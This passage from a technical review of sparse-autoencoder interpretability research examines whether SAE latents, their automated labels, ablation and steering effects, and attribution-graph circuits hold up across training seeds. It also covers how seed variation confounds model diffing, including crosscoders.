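A rating of 8.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how two labels of the same latent would be rated, which Song and colleagues don't report. If relabelling one latent typically gave 8.5, retraining would have lowered the rating very little in the top band, but if it gave 9.8, the drop would be noticeable.

The closest evidence comes from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, in which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled and scored about 250 latents per experiment while changing one part of the procedure at a time. The wording of the labels stayed similar throughout on two automatic measures of text similarity, but the scores changed. The table shows how much of the variation in detection scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean that each latent kept its score when the procedure changed,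 and 0 would mean that its score was all noise.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of activating passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The phrasing of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

A latent's score can legitimately change between text collections, since a latent for legal terms may do badly on program code. A new sample from the same collection should change the scores little, but it had the largest effect on Apertus-8B, and on Pythia its effect was almost as large as that of a new collection. The ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance, which for 250 latents is an overlap of 0.4.

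Averaging over several samples helps. If a single sample has a reliability of $r$, the mean of $n$ samples has

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Reaching 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good, would take about 14 samples on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. With fewer samples, a score of 0.90 for a latent in one run and 0.75 for its match in another is weak evidence of a change, because the same latent could get both scores. Averages over many latents are much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

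The labelling procedure also has to stay the same. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates feature descriptions, found that stronger language models write better labels and that showing them more example passages helps. A team that relabels a retrained dictionary with a newer model could mistake better labelling for a change in the latents.

### Good labels on latents with no match

A label can describe a latent accurately even if no other run contains that latent. Paulo and Belrose labelled every latent in two of their Pythia-160M dictionaries and tested each label on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that didn't. The average detection score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. Latents that reappeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but many found in only one run also scored well.

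| Cosine of the pair | Label in the first run | Score | Score of the partner's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | articles and other common words in legal language | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 0.44 | abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | percent signs after numbers | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | adverbs of frequency such as "often" | 0.94 | 0.99 |

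For the first three rows, Paulo and Belrose deliberately looked for poorly matched pairs with a high score in the first run and a low one in the second. Most poorly matched latents had low or average scores. The examples still show that a latent can have a precise, accurate label and no counterpart in the other run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run misses some interpretable features.

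Gerasimov and colleagues compared labels with how often each latent reappeared across 96 GPT-2 runs. They used SAEBench's labelling procedure with Qwen3-32B as both writer and judge. Stable latents were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect detection score.

That ratio makes the difference in label quality look larger than it probably is. The team scored each label on only 14 passages, and a perfect score requires the judge to be right on all of them. If the judge were right on 90% of passages for every stable latent and 81% for every unstable one, perfect scores would be 4.4 times as common in the stable group.

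By a rough estimate from the team's counts, about 1,020 unstable latents and 6,547 stable ones have acceptable labels, meaning labels that scored above 0.7. That would be 64% of unstable latents and 77% of stable ones if the team labelled the whole dictionary. But by the paper's description, 12 of the 14 test passages came from places where the latent was active. Predicting activation every time would then score at least 0.86, so a score above 0.7 is weak evidence that a label is good.

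Requiring a decent score does little to screen out unstable latents. In the same counts, excluding latents of intermediate stability, about 16% of latents are unstable. Keeping only those with scores above 0.7 lowers this to 13%, while keeping only those with perfect scores lowers it to about 4%. A perfect score is therefore some evidence that a latent is reproducible, but requiring one would also discard many stable latents.

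### What the label describes

A label's content is a better clue to a latent's stability than a moderately high score. Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in labels that scored above 0.7 and found that unstable latents mostly had labels about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable latents more often had labels about phrases, grammar or meaning, such as reflexive pronouns.

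| Word in the label | Reappears in under 5% of runs | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Labels differ even among latents that rarely reappear across runs. Latents that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs have the word "phrase" in their labels five times as often as latents that reappear in less than 5%. The labels are also consistent with what activates the latents, since unstable latents tend to respond to a narrower range of tokens.

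Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much a label's wording reveals about whether its latent is stable. They gave GPT-5 the labels of 50 stable and 50 unstable latents, marked only as 0 or 1. GPT-5 then sorted 100 new labels, half from each group, with an accuracy of 0.88. It was given no activations, directions or example passages.

In practice, this classifier would be more useful for confirming stability than for detecting instability. The test used equal numbers from each group, but the dictionary has about five stable latents for every unstable one. If the accuracy is the same for both groups, 97.5% of the latents classified as stable would be stable, but only 58% of those classified as unstable would be unstable. These percentages leave out the 38% of latents that are neither. With 100 test labels, the accuracy is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

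All of this comes from one GPT-2 dictionary and one labelling model, but Song and colleagues' examples from Pythia-160M fit the pattern. Four of their 25 published pairs include a label about word fragments, and all four are in the three bands with the lowest cosines.

Some stable latents also have labels about spelling. Among the stable latents with labels above 0.7, 11.3% have "substring" in the label. That is about 740 latents, compared with about 400 unstable ones, because stable latents are much more common.

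### Do labels improve as dictionaries become more reproducible?

Longer training makes dictionaries agree more, so if label scores tracked reproducibility, they should rise with the training budget. Ghosh and colleagues found that they rise for only some dictionaries.

| Dictionary | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ReLU, 16K, penalty 0.012 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.713 |
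| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU, 16K, penalty 0.06 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU, 16K, about 80 active | 0.825 | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK, 65K, k = 80 | 0.852 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK, 65K, k = 160 | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.854 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU, 65K, about 160 active | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.842 | 0.823 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that more data does not consistently improve labels. This holds overall, but the narrow ReLU dictionaries for Pythia are an exception. Their scores rose with each increase in data for five of the six sparsity penalties. Among the Qwen dictionaries with about 160 active latents, the longest run had the lowest score for all three kinds of dictionary.

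On Gemma, average label scores differed between 50 million and 500 million training activations by 0.006 for ReLU and 0.003 for BatchTopK. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet fewer than half of the latents at 50 million counted as shared with the longer run. A team that stopped training when its label scores levelled off would therefore stop while individual latents were still changing.

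### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

A control experiment shows most clearly that good labels don't require learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The copies had never learned to predict text, so any well-labelled latents in their dictionaries must come from the text, the architecture or, in one variant, the token embeddings kept from the trained model.

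The team also ran a control in which labelling should fail. They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, so a token such as "cat" had no consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues labelled 100 latents per dictionary and tested the labels mainly by fuzzing. In this test, a language model reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides from the label whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In many settings, dictionaries for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained models, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest Pythia models and narrowed in the larger ones.

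A random network can produce well-labelled latents because it doesn't scramble its input beyond recovery. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where $z$ has few active entries and $\epsilon$ is noise. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon,$$

which has the same sparse coefficients with new directions $WD$. An SAE can still find latents for the original parts, such as individual tokens. Real transformers also have nonlinear layers, and in the team's toy experiments a random two-layer network sometimes made its input look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the result comes from structure already in the text and how much the random network adds.

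Gerasimov and colleagues also found high detection scores in the dictionaries they trained on a random GPT-2, although few of those latents reappeared across seeds. A latent that responds to one word is easy to label even if another run has no latent for that word. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had 16,384 latents, so different runs may have learned latents for different tokens or groups of tokens, though the team didn't test this explanation.

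### The case for label scores

The benchmark paper *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison between trained and random models on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using detection instead of fuzzing. The trained model's dictionaries scored slightly higher, and they did much better on sparse probing and on removing spurious correlations. However, the random model's dictionaries did better on targeted probe perturbation. *SAEBench* also warns that such comparisons are hard to interpret because probes usually work less well on random models.

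The choice of test probably explains only part of the disagreement. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried, which supports using detection. But Heap and colleagues also published detection scores for three Pythia sizes, including 1 billion parameters, and the scores were again similar for trained and random models. Both results are compatible with trained models scoring slightly higher on average, but that difference wouldn't help an analyst decide whether one well-labelled latent reflects something the model learned.

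A better defence is that label scores test only whether a description is accurate, and a latent for the word "Tor" can legitimately pass that test in any model. Heap and colleagues accept this, and say their results don't imply that dictionaries for trained models fail to capture learned features. Label scores and stability are also somewhat related. A GPT-2 dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built from recurring latents had a mean label score of 0.850, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary one.

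Other measures do separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as latents became less tied to single words, while in random models it stayed low. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many of a layer's input latents affect each output latent. These connections were always sparser in trained models, for both ordinary SAEs and the paper's own kind. Both measures test whether a dictionary reflects what the model learned, but neither study checked whether individual latents would reappear with another seed.

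## Do interventions and circuits survive retraining?

Interventions test what a latent does, which can't be read off a label that only describes the texts that activate it. Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution (its coefficient times its decoder direction) from the model's activations and measures how the output changes. Steering adds the direction instead. An analyst who retrains the dictionary, or switches to someone else's, needs to know whether the matching latent would have the same effect.

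### How much do unstable latents affect the model?

Gerasimov and colleagues masked randomly chosen latents in their main GPT-2 dictionary by setting the latents' coefficients to zero and rebuilding the activation from the rest. They masked either N stable latents or 4N unstable ones, using more unstable latents because those activate less often. They then inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured the next-token loss, averaged over ten random draws for each N.

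Masking the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised the loss modestly. Masking a quarter as many stable latents did far more damage. Unstable latents activate less often on average (0.18%, versus 0.44% for stable ones), but because four times as many were masked, they activate about 1.6 times as often in total as the masked stable latents.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The team built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared least often across runs and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It reconstructed activations worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same number of tokens.

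These are averages over ordinary text, so they can hide the importance of a rare latent. Suppose one latent is active on 0.44% of tokens, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.05. The average loss then rises by 0.00022. If another latent is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss there by 5, the average rises by only 0.00005, even though the effect where the latent is active is a hundred times as large. Testing latents in random groups hides a rare one further, because each group also contains hundreds of unimportant latents. Average loss can also stay the same when behaviour changes. If a latent shifts the model from one plausible answer to another, removing it may raise the loss on some texts and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel out.

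The masking test therefore supports the claim that GPT-2's average predictions depend very little on unstable latents as a group. A particular unstable latent could still have an important effect. The test also uses only one dictionary, so it can't show whether an ablation would give the same result in another.

### Does removing the match have the same effect?

Li tested this directly on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector for each patch. Li used three settings, each a combination of encoder, layer and dictionary width. In each setting, Li trained five ReLU dictionaries with different seeds and data orders. Li then sampled 128 latents from each dictionary and matched them one to one with latents in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

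For each pair, Li removed the first latent from the encoder and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. Li then removed the match instead and recorded that change, $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

where both sums run over all the vectors in the output for 500 images that no dictionary had trained on. If the second ablation does nothing, the error is 1. If it has an unrelated effect of equal size, the error is 2. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error when the second effect points the same way as the first but is half as large.

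| Setting | Width | Active latents per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

The ranking doesn't depend on the tolerance. The two DINOv2 settings have pass rates of 7.5% and 61% at a tolerance of 0.1, and 16% and 75% at a tolerance of 0.5.

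Li had also run a development setting on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed. The pass rate was 70% at half that width and 12% at layer 6. The number of active latents may also have changed between settings, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of width or layer.

Passing pairs are concentrated in a minority of latents at layer 6 and in a majority at half width. In the first setting, the 50 latents that pass in every other run account for 200 of the 304 passing pairs. In the other two, such latents account for about 80% of passing pairs. An ablation therefore tends to carry over to every other run or to only a few, much as latents in GPT-2 tend to reappear in nearly all runs or hardly any. The latents that pass in every other run also usually reconstruct more variance than random sets of the same size, though much less consistently at half width.

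Li compared these rates with three controls. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random, frozen decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. When the second dictionary was trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, one pair passed in one setting and none passed in the other.

The zero for random directions is less informative than it looks, because a pass was nearly impossible. Both encoders use 768 dimensions, where the closest of 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with a given latent. Even at the best possible scale, removing that direction would leave an error of about 0.98 at the edited layer. The control with random data is harder to beat, because those dictionaries could learn which directions vary most.

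### What predicts a pass?

Almost no pair passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, but many pairs that met this standard still failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6. When Li fitted cutoffs to the development setting, the best rule required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The usual decoder cutoff is therefore much too loose for transferring an ablation from one dictionary to another.

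The stricter rule was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, mostly because it rejected pairs that passed. Li then tried a rule based on the formula for the difference between two latents' contributions, $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, which also accounts for when and how strongly each latent activates. Predicting a pass when this value was at most 0.25 reduced the errors to between 23 and 34. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but it still did better than the stricter rule on a new sample of latents and images.

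The formula is also fast, taking about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. But agreement at the edited layer doesn't guarantee agreement at the output. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on a third set of images.

Combining several latents from the second dictionary helped little. Li fitted a weighted sum of all their contributions to approximate the first latent, which raised the number of passing pairs at layer 6 from 304 to 345. Among pairs that failed the 0.7 standard, it produced at most 11 passes in any setting. This doesn't rule out the possibility that different runs learn different directions in a shared space, because each contribution still points along its own latent's direction and changing the weights can't undo a rotation. Removing the whole shared space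 in both runs would test this, but Li removed only single latents and their replacements.

Li also tried to name latents after the objects they respond to, but too few latents qualified for a proper comparison. Where both latents in a pair had a name, the names agreed in all 201 passing pairs and in 29 of the 30 failing ones. Two latents can therefore share a description even when removing them has different effects.

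In a toy experiment with known true features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that a learned latent can closely match a feature's direction but never activate when the feature is present, especially when training has gone wrong. Removing such a latent therefore had no effect. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% of the features with a matching latent (a cosine of 0.90 or more) had an inactive match, compared with 9% in a well-trained SAE. Some of the inactive matches had a cosine of almost exactly 1.

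*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that functional measures, such as activation agreement, lag behind decoder agreement. More training may therefore also improve feature directions before it improves their effects.

### From vision encoders to language models

Li's percentages don't transfer to language models. The dictionaries were narrow, used ReLU, and were trained about 80 to 100 times on the patches of only 4,000 images. Edits at layer 11 passed through just one more layer, and the test compared every output vector instead of a next-token prediction.

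The formula for the edited layer does transfer, because it is algebra that doesn't depend on the type of model. It gives a rough estimate for the Pythia-70M dictionaries of Lim and colleagues, in which stable latents and their matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90. For latents that are mostly inactive, this correlation is close to the $\rho$ in the formula. If the coefficients have equal overall size and the decoder cosine is 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.29, which fails. A decoder cosine of 0.98 gives 0.24, which passes. A typical stable latent in those dictionaries may therefore be near the boundary, so it would be unsafe to assume that its ablation carries over.

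*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) is one of two studies that have tested ablations across different language-model dictionaries. It removes one latent at a time and measures the change in the model's next-token probabilities. It compares TopK dictionaries that share their initial weights, and describes the instability it finds as a lower bound on the instability across different seeds. That is reasonable, since a shared start should make dictionaries more alike, but it doesn't indicate how much less stable dictionaries trained from independent seeds would be.

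*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies latents that respond to a single token, across six language models and three SAE families. Removing one of these latents generally lowered the model's score for its token. But the model could depend on a token's latent from one family even when the corresponding latent from another was locally redundant. The paper recommends repeating ablations when switching families. Since the families differ in training method as well as initial weights, the result doesn't show how much would change with the seed alone.

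### Steering

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* provides the closest evidence on steering. It compares ordinary TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M with ones trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty raised the share of live latents that recur across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. To test steering, the researchers sampled 300 live latents from each kind of dictionary, kept those with a valid label, and added each remaining latent's direction while the model continued three prompts. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the output had moved toward the label.

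Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) with the ordinary dictionary and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with the penalized one. The penalized dictionary had fewer attempts because 115 of its 300 latents had no valid label. Counting those latents as failures would lower its rate to 72 of 900 (8.0%), and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance. The doubling therefore applies only to latents that a language model could describe.

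The study also doesn't show that reproducible latents steer better, because the researchers sampled each dictionary separately and didn't compare a latent with its match in another run. They suspect the improvement comes from the penalty eliminating about 90% of the dictionary, which would leave fewer redundant directions to interfere. Label scores were only weakly related to steering success, with a rank correlation of 0.06 without the penalty and 0.14 with it.

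### Can different latents support the same finding?

A causal conclusion could survive retraining even if no individual latent does, provided that some latent in each dictionary plays the same role. *PhysSAE* makes this argument for small networks that solve differential equations. For each of six equations, *PhysSAE* trained three networks, then three SAEs on each network. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of matches exceeded 0.7. With 512 latents in 128 dimensions, random directions would have best matches of about 0.26, so the dictionaries agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

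The causal measure in *PhysSAE* was how widely an ablation's effect spread. For each physical quantity, such as the gradient of the solution, the researchers removed the latent whose activations correlated with it best, then calculated the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the effect. This share averaged 0.32, compared with 0.59 for directions from principal component analysis. *PhysSAE* concludes that this localization is stable even though the latents are not.

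The experiment doesn't establish that the result holds across SAE seeds, because the researchers measured the spread across seeds of the physics network and used only the first SAE for each network. They report a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite gives values from 0.11 to 0.33. Those values may also include differences between physical quantities, in which case the table neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

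The measure also says little about a latent's direction. In these networks the output is a linear function of the layer under study, so the effect of removing latent $k$ at a point $(x,t)$ is

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{out}\,d_k).$$

Because the second factor is the same at every point, the location of the effect depends only on where the latent activates. Two latents with unrelated directions would get identical scores if their activations had the same pattern. The stable finding may be that each dictionary contains some latent that activates in a limited region. This is weaker than finding the same causal unit twice, but it could be enough to support a claim about where a network represents a shock wave.

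Other aggregate intervention scores have the same limitation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random dictionaries matched trained ones on causal editing, so an average score can stay steady even when the latents are very different.

### Do circuits carry over between seeds?

A circuit describes how several latents work together, often across layers. Researchers can look for circuits with an attribution graph, whose edges estimate how strongly each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. If an edge has a weight of 0.3 and the first latent has a coefficient of 2, removing that latent should lower the second one's score by about 0.6.

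Li computes all the edges at once as $W = E\,J\,D$. The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions of the earlier dictionary, and the rows of $E$ are the encoder rows of the later one. $J$ contains the derivatives of the part of the model between them. Suppose each decoder direction in run A is a weighted sum of run B's decoder directions, with the weights in a matrix $P$. Suppose also that each encoder row in run A is a weighted sum of run B's encoder rows, with the weights in a matrix $Q$. Substituting both sums into the formula for run A's edges gives

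$$W_A = Q\,W_B\,P,$$

and an analyst could calculate one run's graph from the other's without matching latents one to one.

Li tested this on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents and k = 32. The score is one minus the ratio of the transferred graph's squared error to the original graph's squared size. An exact transfer scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0.

| Part of run A's graph | How Li used run B | Score between seeds |
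|---|---|---|
| All latents | at most one latent in B for each latent in A | 0.22 |
| All latents | combinations of a few latents | 0.57 |
| A's active latents | combinations, with all of B's latents available | 0.85 |
| A's active latents | combinations, with only B's active latents available | 0.47 |

The first two rows show that the runs have more in common than one-to-one matching can capture. Only 20% of decoder directions had a good enough match in a single latent from the other run. But analysts normally read a graph that includes only active latents, and on that graph the score falls from 0.85 to 0.47.

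The drop comes from the TopK rule, which treats a latent just below the cutoff the same as one far below it. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have scores of 2.00, 1.01 and 0.99 in one run. In another run, their counterparts score 2.00, 0.99 and 1.01. No score has changed by more than 0.02, but the second run keeps the third latent instead of the second, so its graph loses all of the second latent's edges.

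To confirm this, Li restored the tenth of run B's inactive latents that were closest to the cutoff. This recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The result helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical fix, because a tenth of the inactive latents is about 1,600, about 50 times the number of active ones. The problem isn't limited to runs with different seeds, since two runs with the same initial weights but a different data order had almost as large a drop (0.34, compared with 0.38 for different seeds).

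The lost edges may affect the model's behavior less than they affect the graph. In a separate test on a public pair of dictionaries, Li removed single latents at layer 3 and predicted which latents at layer 4 would become active or inactive. Accounting for these switches cut the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li inserted the predicted coefficients into the model to forecast its choice between singular and plural verbs, the error rose from 0.146 to 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

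When latents switch, the dictionary's reconstruction error also changes, which cancels much of their apparent effect inside the model. The newly active latents accounted for only 8% of the change in the verb choice. Part of the disagreement between two seeds' graphs could therefore come from how each dictionary divides an activation between its latents and its error, with little effect on the model's behaviour. This remains a conjecture because Li tested only one task and used different dictionaries from those in the transfer experiment.

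ReLU dictionaries might give more portable graphs, because their coefficients shrink smoothly to zero instead of jumping at a cutoff. In the one ReLU pair that Li examined, latents that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the squared change in coefficients, compared with 73% to 84% in the public TopK pairs. Li didn't compare ReLU graphs across seeds.

Li's transfer scores also cover all the edges between two adjacent layers, whereas a published circuit is usually a few latents chosen to explain one behaviour. A direct test would repeat the whole circuit search with several dictionaries and check whether each resulting circuit predicts the same effects when an analyst intervenes on the model. No one appears to have published such a test across SAE seeds for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a benchmark under review that tests matches between seeds by ablating latents and substituting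 one for another, which would at least provide this comparison for single latents.

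## Can a difference between models be told from a difference between runs?

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what changed between them, for instance whether training a base model to chat gave it new internal signals for refusing requests. In its simplest form, a researcher trains a dictionary on each model, matches the latents, and takes any unmatched latent as something the other model lacks. But that latent might also be missing from a second dictionary trained on the same model with a different seed. On Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found that two such dictionaries shared only 30% of their latents, so 70% could go unmatched in a comparison of two identical models.

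### What the unmatched share tells you

All the numbers in this example are invented. Dictionary A1 has 1,000 latents, and 30% of them have no match in dictionary B, which comes from another model. That looks like 300 differences between the models. However, 25% of A1's latents also have no match in A2, a second dictionary of the first model with a different seed. Suppose model B lacks a share $s$ of the features in A1, and the other latents go unmatched as often as they do between seeds. Then

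$$0.30 = s + (1-s)\times 0.25, \qquad s \approx 0.067.$$

About 67 of the 300 unmatched latents reflect a real difference between the models, and the other 233 are unmatched because the runs differ. A researcher who picked an unmatched latent at random and called it a difference between the models would be wrong 78% of the time.

The estimate is also fragile. If another pair of seeds left 28% unmatched instead of 25%, it would fall from 67 latents to 28. The two percentages also don't show which latents to trust. The number of latents that appear in both A1 and A2 but not in B could be anywhere from 50 to 300, depending on how much the two unmatched groups overlap.

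A latent found in both A1 and A2 could still be missing from model B's dictionary because of that dictionary's seed. Suppose the latent appears in 90% of dictionaries trained on any model that has the feature. If model B has the feature, a single dictionary of model B will lack the latent 10% of the time, but three independent dictionaries will all lack it only 0.1% of the time.

### How much of the mismatch comes from the dictionary?

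Most comparisons between models use activations on the same text. Cosine similarity doesn't work for them, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. They trained ReLU dictionaries with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. They then recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent over 1 million tokens.

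They also ran the same search on a second Pythia model and on a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia. The table gives the mean best correlations. The last column shows how much of the gap between the Mamba score and a perfect score of 1 also appears when comparing two dictionaries of the same model.

| Dictionaries | Same model, new dictionary seed | Second Pythia model | Mamba | Share of gap already present |
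|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, small models | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 61% |
| TopK, small models | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 77% |
| 2.8-billion-parameter models | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 59% |

For the small ReLU dictionaries, changing the dictionary seed lowers the mean matching score by 0.194. Changing the Pythia model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only a further 0.044. The direction of the search matters more than the architecture, since starting from Mamba's latents and searching in Pythia gives a mean of 0.74 instead of 0.68. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to Mamba having more layers of simple latents, which are easier to match.

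Random dictionaries with the same sparsity had a mean similarity below 0.2, so searching through many latents does not by itself explain the similarity. But without the same-model baseline, a reader could easily attribute the whole gap between 0.681 and 1 to a difference between transformers and Mamba.

The team also compared the models latent by latent, subtracting each Pythia latent's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. For more than 60% of latents, the two correlations differed by less than 0.05. The subtraction matters most for abstract latents, because two latents for the same broad theme can respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. A latent whose best correlation in Mamba is 0.40 may look specific to Pythia, but it no longer does if its best correlation in the second Pythia model is only 0.42.

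Wang and colleagues could not identify any latent as specific to one architecture, though their dictionaries may have missed rare features that differ between the models.

### Similar spaces, different latents

Two models could also arrange their concepts similarly without sharing individual latents. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* by pairing latents whose activations correlated best and then comparing the geometry of the two sets of decoder directions.

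They used two measures that don't change if one of the spaces is rotated. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of those dimensions that correlate best across the paired latents, and averages those correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) lists the distance between every pair of latents within each model and correlates the two lists. For example, the RSA score rises if "happy" is closer to "sad" than to "Tuesday" in both models. For comparison, they also computed both scores with the latents paired at random.

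SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was much lower, at 0.195, though still far above its random baseline of 0.0004. The models therefore share a good deal of structure, but the distances between individual latents agree only loosely.

These scores cover only the latents that were easiest to match. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained. A latent that exists in only one model would almost certainly be among the discarded 80%, so a high score isn't evidence that such latents are rare.

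Same-model comparisons show how much the baseline can vary. Two dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers. The two different Gemma models scored higher than this, probably because their dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens each, compared with 100 million for the Pythia dictionaries. But budget can't be the only factor, because two dictionaries of a one-layer model of children's stories scored 0.94 after about 123 million tokens, although with a lighter filter. A seed baseline taken from another model or another kind of dictionary could therefore be badly wrong.

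Lan and colleagues also compared Pythia-70M's layers with one another. Public dictionaries trained on 8.2 billion tokens showed clear similarity between middle and later layers, while the team's own dictionaries, trained on 100 million tokens, showed almost none for some of the same pairs. The training text and k also differed, so training budget may not explain the whole difference. But an analyst who had only the team's dictionaries would have concluded that those layers represent different things.

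### One dictionary for two models

A joint dictionary avoids matching by learning latents for both models at once. The most common kind is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. To compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, a crosscoder works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, which gives two activations, $h^{base}$ and $h^{chat}$.
2. The encoder combines them into a single coefficient for each latent, $f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j^{base}\cdot h^{base} + e_j^{chat}\cdot h^{chat} + b_j)$.
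3. Each model has its own decoder direction for the latent, $d_j^{base}$ or $d_j^{chat}$, and the crosscoder rebuilds both activations from the same coefficients.
4. Training lowers both reconstruction errors. In the original version, it also lowers an L1 penalty, the sum of $f_j\,(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert)$ over all latents.

If a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with

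$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert)}\right).$$

A latent with equal chat and base lengths scores 0.5 and counts as shared. One with a chat length of 1 and a base length of 0.05 scores 0.975, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.9, so it counts as chat-only.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another joint design, which can cover more than two models. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes only that model's activation, and uses the coefficients to reconstruct every model's activation. This favours shared concepts, because a feature that exists in only one model is hard to reconstruct from another model's activations. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that such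 methods align latents only by their index, while each model keeps its own encoder and decoder.

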